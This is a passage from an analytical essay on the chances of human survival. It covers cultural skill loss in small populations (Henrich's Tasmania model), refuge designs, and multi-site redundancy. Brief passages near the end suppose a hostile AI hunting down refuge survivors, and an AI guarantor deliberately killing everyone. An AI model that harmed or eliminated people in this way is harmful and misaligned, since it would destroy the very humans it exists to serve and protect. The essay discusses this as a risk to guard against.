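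People who want humanity to survive may also care about its songs, religions and languages as much as its DNA, and a world with only one way of life would have lost most of these for good. Members of small cultures could fairly object that a guarantee covering only the largest ones treats theirs as expendable. A guarantor who accepts this should make protecting small cultures a separate promise, because it concerns what makes survival worth having, whereas diversity kept as insurance affects whether anyone survives at all.

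### How a small population forgets

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled how a population can lose a skill even though everyone tries to learn from the best, in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Each of N people tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake. The parameter α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how widely the copies vary. Henrich assumes that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good copies.

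The best of N people is then, on average, β ln N above the group's average, while the average copy falls α − 0.577β short of the best. The difference between the two is the change in average skill each generation:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Average skill rises if the number of learners, N, is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577) and falls if N is smaller. If β is 1 and α is 8, in arbitrary units of skill, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.9 a generation, and with 800 it falls by about 0.7. An easier skill with an α of 6 needs only about 230 learners, so a group of 800 would keep improving at that skill while getting worse at the harder one.

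Henrich estimated that Tasmania had roughly 800 adults of each sex, excluding the old, when Europeans arrived. He started with an estimated 4,000 people, left out children and the old, and halved the remainder because men and women did different work. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time of contact, Tasmanians used about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

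The archaeological record seems to show some of the losses. At the Rocky Cape site, people left three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Fish bones vanished from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago. Meanwhile, the islanders' stone tools became finer, which fits the model if stone tools were easier to learn to make.

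Other archaeologists had argued that Tasmanians gave up these things because they no longer needed them in their climate. Henrich answered by comparing the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar or harsher climate and hunted similar animals. The Fuegians used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn canoes, and making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with peoples further north. Henrich assumes that Tasmanians were as capable as anyone else, so he attributes the difference to the number of people each group could learn from.

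### The dispute over Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If isolation had made them lose their most difficult skills, they should have stopped making these things before they stopped making bone points.

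They also object to the model on the grounds that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best performer on the island. Skill depends heavily on practice, so a group that loses its experts could compensate by training for longer. A group that gets worse at net fishing might eat more of other foods and still keep its nets.

If the model is right, larger populations should also have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested this against at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Six did not find the expected link, and the two that did were of peoples who grew some of their own food. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had also found this pattern in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), where larger populations had richer and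 more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the negative studies should have counted everyone who shares information. A band of a few hundred that trades and marries with its neighbours may learn from thousands. They also noted that Henrich's paper had already allowed for learning from parents. If a share p of learners copy the best performer and the rest copy their parents, skill changes at p times the original rate, but the population size needed to maintain it stays the same. This result seems optimistic, because the formula implies that children lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. If they copied their parents as imperfectly as others copy the best performer, the population would probably need to be larger.

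Henrich and colleagues left the evidence on Tasmania for a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it. Their critics, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, also made a concession in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), saying that they had not rejected the relevance of population size outright, only its use to explain the archaeological record. Vaesen's earlier simulations, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had reproduced Henrich's main result with an ordinary bell curve, although a falling population had a somewhat weaker effect.

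The critics seem right that one simple tool is weak evidence for a general loss of skill in Tasmania. But the mechanism is plausible wherever people learn from the most skilled and a skill is hard to copy. A guarantor can treat it as a danger to watch for, but can't use it to calculate a minimum population until someone measures α and β for real skills.

### What happened in the laboratory

In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues used a computer game to test the effect of group size. According to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, 366 male students watched a demonstration of how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net, then had 15 trials to draw either one. The game awarded food for good designs. The students played in groups of two, four, eight or 16. Between trials, they could see the others' scores and study how to build a tool.

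The net was the harder task. By the last trial, nobody was drawing it in 8 of the 15 pairs, 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of 16. Derex and colleagues concluded that larger groups are better at keeping complex skills.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a lone player would have had an 80% chance of choosing the arrowhead at the end. Both members of a pair would then choose it 64% of the time, but all 16 members of a large group only about 3% of the time. The results were close to what this calculation predicts. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that large groups made individuals more skilful, but it does show that a skill is less likely to disappear when more people might practise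 it, which matters more for survival.

Other experiments gave conflicting results on whether larger groups produce more improvement. In *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, Kempe and Mesoudi had 80 people solve jigsaw puzzles and reported a benefit from larger groups. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four others. The planes flew further over successive generations of participants only when each person had one other person to copy, possibly because several designs were too much to remember at once.

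In a further experiment, *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept group size at six and changed who could learn from whom. They asked each group to develop a virtual medicine over 72 trials. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports a total of 144 students, which makes 24 groups. Players combined three ingredients at a time, and some combinations unlocked better ingredients along one of two paths, A or B. The best medicines required the third discovery on both paths.

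In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after each trial. The other groups consisted of three pairs, which worked separately for the first half of the game and then occasionally exchanged visitors. None of the fully connected groups made both discoveries, while seven of the 12 partly connected groups did.

The fully connected groups did better at first, but their players quickly copied whatever scored well. Each group therefore committed to one path and, on average, found its best medicine after only 35 trials. The separate pairs often took different paths and combined their discoveries when they met. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, however, all three pairs happened to choose the same path.

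### How much contact to keep

New ingredients in this game were easy to learn, so isolated pairs were unlikely to forget what they knew. Derex and Boyd point out that small isolated groups outside the laboratory should lose more skills, and that the best arrangement is probably somewhere between full contact and none. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) reach the same conclusion in *Divide and conquer*, using a simulation in which culture accumulates fastest at intermediate levels of separation.

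The ten communities therefore need enough contact to recover a lost skill, but not so much that all ten adopt the same methods. The Inuit of far north-western Greenland, for example, lost the knowledge of how to make kayaks and bows after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their elders. They went without both for about 40 years, until Inuit from the Baffin Island area arrived and taught them again. If those visitors had belonged to the same community, they might have lost the same elders.

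Contact also spreads disease, but people can share knowledge without meeting. The communities could exchange messages, videos and tools during an epidemic and send apprentices when it was over. Keeping the communities different from one another is harder. In the medicine experiment, players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery in almost 70% of cases. If one community bred a better wheat, the other nine would have good reason to switch to it, and a single wheat disease could then threaten all ten. A guarantor could pay some communities to keep growing the older crops.

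### More different in culture than in genes

Groups of people differ far more in culture than in genes. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath showed this for neighbouring countries in 2009, using answers to the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire about beliefs and values. On average, about 8% of the variation in answers lay between neighbouring countries rather than within them, compared with about 0.5% of genetic variation. This is probably because migrants bring their genes with them, but they and their children tend to adopt local customs. In 2020, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues extended the method to 80 countries and found much larger cultural distances between some of them. The United States, for example, is culturally several times further from Egypt than from Canada.

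Even so, in each pair of countries, 92% of the variation in answers was between people from the same country, so a refuge populated from one country would keep much of the world's range of opinion. It would keep far less of the culture that members of a group share only with each other, of which language is the clearest example.

People speak roughly 7,000 languages. The linguistic counterpart of heterozygosity is the chance that two people drawn at random have different mother tongues. Worldwide it is about 97%, because even Mandarin, the most common mother tongue, is the first language of fewer than one person in eight. A refuge drawn from a single population would keep about 85 to 95% of human heterozygosity, but if everyone in it had the same mother tongue, its linguistic diversity would be zero and it would preserve only one of the roughly 7,000 languages.

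A worldwide lottery would preserve genes better than languages, because one person can carry a rare gene variant but a language needs a group of speakers. If the city drew its million residents at random from eight billion people, it would get about one speaker of a language that has 10,000, and that person would have nobody to speak it with. It would get about 125 speakers of a language that has a million. Only about 400 languages have that many speakers, so more than nine-tenths of the world's languages would have fewer than 125 speakers in the city, scattered across a large area. To preserve both genes and languages, a guarantor could draw villages and neighbourhoods instead of individuals, though neighbours share more of their genes than strangers do.

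Useful knowledge can disappear with a language. In 2021, Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte examined records of medicinal plants from North America, north-western Amazonia and New Guinea. More than three-quarters of the recorded uses appeared in only one language. Many of the remedies may not work, and a translator could write down the ones that do. Even so, a refuge would keep little of this knowledge if all its founders came from one place.

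### Hanson's case against a single world culture

The economist Robin Hanson argues that the loss of separate cultures is a danger. In his essays on what he calls cultural drift, he compares cultures to species, which stay adapted because they vary and the poorly adapted die out. For most of history there were many thousands of small cultures, and famine, disease or conquest destroyed those with harmful customs. Over the past few centuries these cultures have merged into nations whose elites increasingly share one outlook. Fewer cultures now fail, and customs change faster. He thinks that with little variety, weak selection and rapid change, shared values can drift in harmful directions with nothing to correct them.

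Hanson's main example is today's low fertility. He doesn't expect the same trouble with technology or business methods, because firms try many different ones and those that choose badly go bankrupt. The danger is in values that nearly everyone shares, because there is no successful rival to copy.

One objection is that the world is far from being one culture, as the survey distances show. Fertility has fallen in countries as different as Italy, Iran and South Korea, which suggests that contraception, schooling and the cost of raising children may matter more than shared values. Hanson could reply that these countries now share values about schooling and careers, and it's hard to separate the two explanations.

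Critics can also point out that selection has not stopped, since groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews still have large families. Hanson himself expects groups like these to replace the shrinking majority. That would be a great change, and much that the majority values might be lost, but humanity would survive. His argument is therefore better evidence of a threat to modern civilisation than to the species.

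The argument is stronger for a small preserved population, which may contain no such groups. Ten communities with different customs would be more likely than a city with a single culture to include at least one group that kept its numbers up.

In the past, selection between cultures often worked through starvation and war. A guarantor could hardly let a community die so that the others could learn from its mistakes. But customs can fail without anyone dying if people are free to leave and communities can see how the others are doing. The drawback is that free movement might also make the communities more alike.

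### Archives and AI tutors

Records could stop the gradual decline in Henrich's model. Learners in the model can copy only living people, so each generation starts from what the last one kept. If they could copy a permanent record of a master at work, every generation would fall short of the same master by about the same amount, and the losses would not build up. The number of living practitioners would then matter much less, if the record captured the skill and people could learn from it.

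Readers of *The Tasmania Effect* (Farrell, 2010), a blog post about Henrich's model, disagreed about whether manuals can preserve technical knowledge. One argued that modern societies have written down almost everything they need. Another added that people first built every machine without a manual, so they should be able to rebuild it with one. A third replied that those inventors had suppliers, tools and other experts around them, and were making only one new thing at a time.

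The United States had all of those advantages when it tried to remake Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, reported that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers succeeded after years of delay. They also discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which the first makers could not have recorded because they did not know it.

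A manual also can't provide practice. Suppose one person in 10,000 needs a certain operation each year. Surgeons in the city would perform it about 100 times a year, and those in one of the ten communities about once. In the shelter, somebody would need it about once every 20 years, so the surgeon might never have done it before.

An AI tutor could help more than a book, because it can answer questions, watch a learner through a camera and set simulated cases for practice. In Henrich's terms, good teaching lowers α. But a tutor trained on written records might lack the same unwritten steps, and its lessons would have left out the impurity in Fogbank. It also needs power and working computers, so the breakdown that made people need the skill could also stop the tutor. And people who leave all the work to AI may have little reason to take the lessons.

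If one AI system taught all ten communities, the communities would also tend to learn the same methods and the same mistakes. Researchers use a cultural version of effective population size to measure how fast a population loses cultural variety by chance. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that learning from a single teacher can make this size substantially smaller, which means variety is lost faster. The model isn't about AI, but the result probably applies to any teacher with a very large class. Using separately developed AI tutors alongside local human teachers would reduce the problem.

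An archive or tutor seems a good supplement to people who practise the skills needed to stay alive, but a poor replacement for them. The most reliable evidence that a community can still make a water pump is that someone there made one recently.

### What the three populations could keep

Henrich's formula roughly compares the most difficult skill each population could keep without records. The table uses his estimate for Tasmania that about one person in five is in the pool of learners for a given skill.

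| Population | Learners | Hardest skill it could keep (α/β) |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 100 | 5.2 |
| Tasmania | 800 | 7.3 |
| One of the ten communities, isolated | 2,000 | 8.2 |
| Ten communities in full contact | 20,000 | 10.5 |
| Single city | 200,000 | 12.8 |

*Higher values mean skills that are harder to copy accurately. Nobody has measured where real skills fall on this scale.*

The shelter does worst, with an eighth as many learners as Tasmania and much more complicated equipment to maintain. The city has 2,000 times as many people as the shelter, but the skills it can keep are only about two and a half times as difficult, because the difficulty a population can manage depends on the logarithm of its size.

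The city's advantage may be smaller still, because its residents would specialise. If only 50 of the 200,000 repair turbines, the pool for that skill is 50 people. Specialists get more practice, which may more than make up for their small numbers. But *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* argues that dividing a population into guilds can add skills and also make them easier to lose. The boat accident that drowned 15 men from Tristan da Cunha could have wiped out a whole trade if they had all belonged to it.

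Hein and colleagues list passing on knowledge among the basic requirements for a starship, and suggest that longer voyages need more people to keep the necessary skills. The shelter can't add people, so it would have to rely on records, simpler equipment and more than one trained person for every vital job. Its 500 residents would probably still share one way of life, with no neighbours to learn from if that way of life stopped working.

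Together, the ten communities can keep more skills than any of them could alone, and their ten sets of customs are unlikely to all fail in the same way. This benefit would be much smaller if the founders all came from the same place, spoke the same language and farmed from the same manual. The city could set aside districts for different languages and ways of farming, but the districts would still depend on the same supply systems.

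## Separate refuges on Earth

A regional disaster could kill everyone in a single city, and doubling the city's population would do little to prevent that. A second city on another continent might survive.

### When separation helps more than numbers

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of destroying any given site. If everyone lives at one site, there is a 10% chance that the catastrophe kills them all. If they live at five sites that survive or fail independently, the chance of losing all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

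Real sites are rarely so independent. A single cause, such as a hidden flaw in a water pump that every site uses, can destroy several sites at once. This is called a common-cause failure. A simple way to allow for it is to assume that a fixed share of each site's failure probability comes from a cause that hits every site together. If the share is 5%, the shared cause has a probability of 0.005, so about one catastrophe in 200 destroys all five sites, 500 times as often as in the first calculation.

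| Sites | No shared cause | 1% from a shared cause | 5% from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 72 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |

*The chance that one catastrophe destroys every site, if each site has about a 10% chance of failing.*

With a 5% share, adding a second site makes everyone's death about seven times less likely, but going from five sites to ten makes almost no difference. A guarantor with five sites should therefore spend its money on giving them different pumps rather than on building more.

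Dividing a fixed population among more sites also makes each group smaller and probably weaker, but it can still improve the chance that someone survives a single catastrophe. If one large group has a 10% chance of failing, five independent small groups are safer as long as each has less than about a 63% chance of failing, because the chance of all five failing is then below about 10% (0.63^5 ≈ 0.1). The drawbacks of small groups matter more over several generations. If the shelter's 500 people split into five groups of 100, each group would have an effective size of about 22, and after about three generations the average child would be as inbred as a child of first cousins. To avoid this, the groups would have to exchange partners, and each exchange could carry disease.

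### Resettling a lost site

Separate sites are much more useful if the survivors can refill an empty one. Without refilling, two sites that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out in any year would last about 1,500 years on average, because the first loss comes after 500 years and the remaining site lasts another 1,000.

If the survivors resettle the lost site after 20 years on average, the remaining site has about a 1 in 51 chance of failing before they do. The pair usually recovers from dozens of losses before both sites are empty at once. If a is the yearly rate of loss at each site and b is the yearly rate of resettlement, the average time until both are empty is (3a + b)/(2a²). With a = 0.001 and b = 0.05, that is about 26,500 years.

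By the same method, three sites would last about 450,000 years on average if the survivors could refill one site at a time. But if 5% of each site's risk came from a shared cause, that cause would strike about once every 20,000 years, and adding more sites could not raise the average beyond that. The chance of lasting 1,000 years would be at most 95%, below Shaffer's 99%. Meeting his standard would require the shared cause to account for no more than about 1% of each site's risk.

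Resettlement also depends on the surviving communities having people to spare. If one of the ten communities died out, each of the other nine could send 1,000 people to the empty site. At 1% growth a year, all ten would be back to 10,000 in about 11 years. Communities with Japan's birth rate could send settlers too, but would never replace the people they sent. The settlers would have to know what killed the previous residents, because a disease that persisted in local animals could kill the settlers too, and visitors could carry it back to their own communities.

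### Designing a refuge

A refuge is a place where a group could live through a catastrophe that kills people elsewhere. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, list the qualities that would make one succeed:

- isolation from the catastrophe and its aftermath
- secrecy, to protect it from desperate outsiders
- self-sufficiency
- continuous occupation, because nobody knows when a catastrophe will come
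- accessibility to people who are not already inside
- desirability, so that people want to live there
- pleasantness once they do
- a way to monitor the outside world
- enough founders to repopulate it
- seeds, tools and libraries for rebuilding

Some of these conflict. A refuge that outsiders can easily reach in an emergency, for example, is hard to keep secret.

The gold standard for Baum and his colleagues is surface-independence, or complete isolation from the Earth's surface. A refuge could achieve this underground, underwater or in space. Its residents would need food that doesn't depend on the weather above. Stored food takes up space, and growing plants may require some connection to the surface. Making food chemically uses less energy than growing it, though people may not enjoy eating it. An underground refuge can also overheat, so Baum and his colleagues suggest piping the heat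 into running groundwater or building the refuge inside ice.

A surface-independent refuge closely resembles the shelter, including its dependence on machinery.

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, takes a similar idea from safety engineering. Engineers protect dangerous systems with several barriers, which should be independent of one another, different in kind, and each enough to prevent disaster alone. A medieval castle, for example, had a moat, high walls and then soldiers with boiling oil, so an enemy who crossed the moat by boat still needed a ladder to scale the walls.

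Jebari proposes an underground refuge for about 150 people aged 18 to 40, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and enough supplies for decades. The government would choose most residents at random, as it does jurors, and replace them every year or so. A few engineers, doctors, psychologists and gardeners would join them. Frozen embryos would add genetic diversity. As a rough guide to the cost, he cites a nuclear-armed submarine with a crew of 155, which costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would cost far less than a base on the Moon.

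People would live in the refuges all the time because anyone who fled to one during a pandemic might already carry the disease. Jehn (2026) adds that most catastrophes would probably give too little warning for people to set up a refuge in time.

Jebari's yearly change of residents partly reopens this gap. He suggests quarantining newcomers for at least a few weeks, but a few weeks would not be long enough to catch a disease that stayed hidden for three months. Several refuges could reduce the danger by changing residents at different times. A disease that spread unnoticed for three months could enter all five refuges if they all changed residents in January, but at most two if they spaced their changes evenly through the year. The refuges should also use different reactor designs, for the same reason that the five sites needed different pumps.

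The residents come from a large population and expect to return to one, so they need not worry much about genetic drift or forgotten skills. Jebari's refuge only has to sustain people through a few bad decades, while the shelter's 500 people have to last for centuries.

### Islands and whole countries

Islands can keep people separate without needing a reactor. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, would look for an island several thousand kilometres from large settlements, with a population of 100 to 1,000, fertile land, its own energy, a harbour and a mountain at least a kilometre high where people could escape a tsunami. They expect only a few of the world's roughly one million islands to qualify.

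Quarantine kept American Samoa and New Caledonia free of deaths from the 1918 influenza pandemic. But migratory birds can carry influenza past any quarantine, and a single disaster can kill everyone on a small island. An eruption on Martinique in 1902 killed 30,000 people, leaving two survivors. Turchin and Green therefore want refuges on different kinds of islands. A tropical island might stay warm enough to live on during a nuclear winter, when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, while a mountainous polar island might stay cool enough during extreme warming.

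In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Boyd and Wilson (2021) consider whole island nations instead, and find Australia, Iceland and New Zealand the most promising. An island nation has hospitals, universities and farms, and its residents don't need to be persuaded to move underground.

Baum and Adams (2022) argue in *Pandemic Refuges* that a refuge need not be an island. They studied China and Western Australia, which kept COVID-19 rare for most of the pandemic's first two years. By 18 January 2022, Western Australia had reported 0.34 deaths per 100,000 people and China 0.39, compared with about 255 in the United States. Outsiders suspected that China was undercounting deaths, but Baum and Adams did not think this changed the overall conclusion.

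During the COVID-19 pandemic, China and Western Australia both had governments able to close borders and populations that mostly wanted them closed. China has the world's longest land border and was where the pandemic began, while Western Australia is a sparsely populated, democratic state separated from the rest of its country only by desert. Both kept trading, which makes them "open" refuges in Baum and Adams's terms, rather than "closed" refuges, which would allow no contact with outsiders.

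Both eventually gave up. The Omicron variant spread so easily that Western Australia would have needed much stricter isolation to keep it out. By then most residents had been able to get vaccinated, and the state opened its border on 2 March 2022. China held out longer, and locked down Shanghai so strictly that food ran short. In December 2022 it dropped most of its restrictions, although many of its oldest people had not had a booster, and the virus reached most of the population within about two months. Outside researchers have generally put the deaths at one to two million, or about 70 to 140 per 100,000 people, which is still well below the American rate of almost a year earlier.

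The delay probably saved many lives, because it gave people time to get vaccines. In a pandemic without a vaccine, an open refuge might only postpone the deaths. The two refuges also show how separate refuges can fail from a common cause. They differed in politics, culture and population density, and both kept the virus rare for two years, but the same variant led both to abandon their policies within a year.

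More recent work compares countries across several kinds of catastrophe. Jehn's *No place to hide* summarises a 2026 review of 152 documents. During COVID-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally scored worse on a standard index of readiness for epidemics. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

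The review also found that "there is no place on Earth which is a complete refuge". Isolation helps a country keep out a disease but leaves it far from help if its power grid fails. A country with a large industrial base could make food after a loss of sunlight but relies more on digital systems. Australia looks best overall because of its location, farmland and energy supplies. Live Science's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?* lists Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand next. Iceland is one of the three best refuges from a pandemic but would be a poor one after a loss of sunlight because it is so far north.

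The ranking depends partly on how often documents mention each country, so a guarantor can't use it to estimate how likely Australians are to survive. David Denkenberger, who was not involved in the review, told Live Science that researchers should next estimate how likely and how severe each catastrophe is. Governments may also neglect their countries' potential role as refuges. Boyd and Wilson (2025) complain that New Zealand's draft briefing on long-term hazards covered familiar local disasters but left out nuclear war, very large eruptions elsewhere and engineered pandemics.

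| Refuge | Population | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jebari's underground refuge | About 150 | War, fallout and pandemics | Dependence on machinery |
| Remote island | 100 to 1,000 | Pandemics and distant wars | Tsunamis, storms and eruptions |
| Large island nation | Millions | Pandemics and, in the south, loss of sunlight | Dependence on imports |
| Region with closed borders | Millions or more | Pandemics it can contain | Very infectious diseases |

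*The main proposals for refuges on Earth.*

### Beckstead's doubts

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) questions whether purpose-built refuges would add much. A refuge would help only if a catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could then help civilisation recover when people outside could not.

Many disasters fail one of these tests. In what Beckstead calls overkill, such as an attack by a runaway AI, the people in the refuge would die too. In underkill, such as an earthquake, enough people survive elsewhere that the refuge is unnecessary. Refuges also do little about permanent damage to the environment. Beckstead found only two proposed disasters in which people in a refuge might plausibly be the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction, and he considered even these doubtful: a pandemic engineered to kill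 everyone, and a war with cobalt bombs, which would spread long-lasting radiation.

The world also has many accidental refuges. Switzerland has enough bunker space for its whole population, with food for about four and a half months. Nuclear submarines carry crews of over 100 and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. These places were not designed to repopulate the Earth. For example, Mount Weather, a bunker for the US government, was originally all-male. Still, a new refuge would add less protection because these places already exist.

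Beckstead sees some possible benefits in refuges. After a global crop failure, a secret refuge could keep its food while people elsewhere fought over theirs, though its supply would be tiny compared with the remaining grain stores and livestock. After a social collapse, a refuge might be the only place where skilled people, food and tools were already together. But he suspects that spending on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or on learning to produce food in a crisis, would do more good than spending on refuges.

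Turchin and Green reply that even a 1% better chance of survival is worth having. That is true if the refuge is cheap, but it doesn't answer Beckstead's point that the money might achieve more elsewhere. Jebari argues for refuges as protection against disasters that nobody has foreseen, since no one can fund specific prevention for those. Beckstead answers that unforeseen disasters would probably also do too much or too little damage for a refuge to matter. He seems too confident, especially since he considered only one catastrophe at a time. A war followed by a pandemic could leave far fewer survivors than either alone.

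His doubts also depend on the world having billions of people. An earthquake would not wipe out eight billion people, but it might kill everyone in the shelter. If a guarantor kept only the shelter's 500 people alive, there would be no Swiss bunkers or submarine crews to fall back on, and a second site would matter far more than it does today.

### How few survivors would be too few

Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how likely a collapse of civilisation would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She considered three cases:

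- If half the world's people died but infrastructure and climate were unharmed, she thought extinction "exceedingly unlikely".
- If 90% died, leaving 800 million people with ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter, she thought it very unlikely.
- If 99.99% died, leaving 800,000 people in similar or worse conditions, she thought it fairly unlikely.

Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even if infrastructure and the climate are undamaged.

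Rodriguez's reasoning depends heavily on survivors being split into separate groups. Suppose eight million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in eight groups of a million with the same 99% risk, the chance that all eight die out is 92%. Larger groups would probably have a lower risk, though, and Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group of a million would be so likely to die out.

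The calculation also assumes that the groups' fates are independent, which Rodriguez acknowledges makes extinction look less likely than it is. If there were a 5% chance of something that killed all 800 groups, the chance of extinction would rise from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 20. She argues that such an event is hard to imagine because catastrophes affect regions unevenly, and a nuclear winter that ended farming in the north might spare parts of the south.

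She also expects leftover food and other goods to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years while they learn to farm or fish. Learning these skills could be hard. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt there, while the Inuit around them lived as usual. But one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them would already have the skills they needed.

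The ten communities have slightly more people than Rodriguez's turning point, and the shelter has far fewer. Her estimates are for scattered survivors of a disaster, so a prepared community with stored food should have better odds. But the estimates cover only about one generation, so they are a poor guide to survival over 1,000 years.

Some people already live in the isolation that refuge designers want. Beckstead cites an estimate that there are more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. They know how to live without modern technology and rarely meet anyone who could infect them. He thinks it would be very hard for a single catastrophe to kill them all. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Indian Ocean and drive visitors away, apparently survived the 2004 tsunami unharmed.

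But these groups did not agree to be humanity's insurance, and many of their members could die from ordinary diseases if survivors of a catastrophe came looking for help. Many of the groups also live in the Amazon, where a severe drought could affect a large number of them at once. If only they survived, most of the world's languages and knowledge would be lost. A guarantor should leave them alone because they want to be left alone, and should not count on them in its plans.

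### Threats that distance does not stop

Distance works best against disasters confined to one region, such as floods and local wars. It works against a pandemic only if people can also close their borders, and even then someone determined to kill everyone might spread an engineered disease from aircraft or through animals. Dust or smoke high in the atmosphere can dim sunlight everywhere, so even sites at different latitudes need stored food. Distance also doesn't protect against falling birth rates.

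A hostile AI with worldwide reach is probably the hardest case. Beckstead thinks such a system could easily kill people in refuges. Turchin and Green are slightly more hopeful. They suggest that a hostile AI might decide that hunting down small groups that posed no threat would take too many resources, and that a drone army given a wrong command might run out of fuel or ammunition before it reached a remote island.

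The drone example is plausible because the danger ends when the drones run out of fuel. The argument that a search would take too many resources is weaker. An AI with its own factories and aircraft could wait until searching took few resources, and Turchin and Green accept that its calculation might change over time. It might also kill remote groups without looking for them, for instance by taking over their land and water. People who survived only because an AI had not yet made the effort to kill them would have nominal survival at best.

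An AI could be a common cause of failure even if it weren't hostile. If one system managed the water supply in all ten communities, a single faulty update could cut off water to all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that unexpected combinations of failures may defeat several protections at once, and recommends independent backups and ways to keep working without AI. Such backups would help after a faulty update, but much less against a system trying to kill people. If a single AI guarantor had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of deliberately killing everyone, the ten communities would have at most a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, the same as the shelter with its failing machinery.

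## How many people a self-sufficient society needs

A refuge cut off from the rest of the world has to make or repair everything its residents need. How many people this takes depends on how complicated their equipment is. A forager can replace a broken spear in an afternoon. To replace a failed air pump, the residents would need metal, an electric motor and airtight seals, as well as other people and tools to make each of those.

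### Three levels of technology

At the simplest level, people live by foraging or simple farming and make their tools from stone, bone and wood. Most adults can do most of the work, so the number of different jobs hardly limits how small the group can be. Accidents, inbreeding and bad luck in births set the minimum size instead. Tasmania's few thousand people lasted about 10,000 years at this level.

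The next level is pre-industrial farming with crafts, which adds ploughs, pottery, woven cloth and iron. Some people must mine ore, make charcoal and forge metal while others grow their food. We can roughly estimate the number of adults needed by multiplying the number of trades by the people in each, then dividing by the share of adults whom farming leaves free. Suppose a society needs 30 trades with five people in each, and one adult in ten can work full-time at a craft. It would need 1,500 adults, or about 2,250 people if two-thirds are adults. With 100 trades, about as many as had written rules in Paris in the 1260s, it would need 7,500 people.

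These inputs are only illustrative, but they suggest that each of the ten communities is large enough for this level and that the shelter is too small. The shelter would have only about 33 adults free for crafts, enough for six trades. Having more people also can't make up for missing materials. The Norse in Greenland depended on Europe for much of their iron, partly because they had so little wood for smelting.

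Modern industry adds electricity, engines, synthetic fertiliser, drugs and electronics. Estimates of how many people it needs range from 110 to a billion, mainly because some count hours of work and others count specialised skills.

### Counting hours

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asks whether settlers on Mars who lost all help from Earth would have enough time to keep themselves alive. He divides their work into about 30 activities in five domains:

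- managing the ecosystem, including air, water, crops and waste
- producing energy
- industry, from mining to making clothes
- constructing and maintaining buildings
- social activities, including childcare, health care, meals and entertainment

He estimates how many hours a lone settler would need for each activity in a Martian year of 687 days. The total is about 58,700 hours, but the year has only 16,487.

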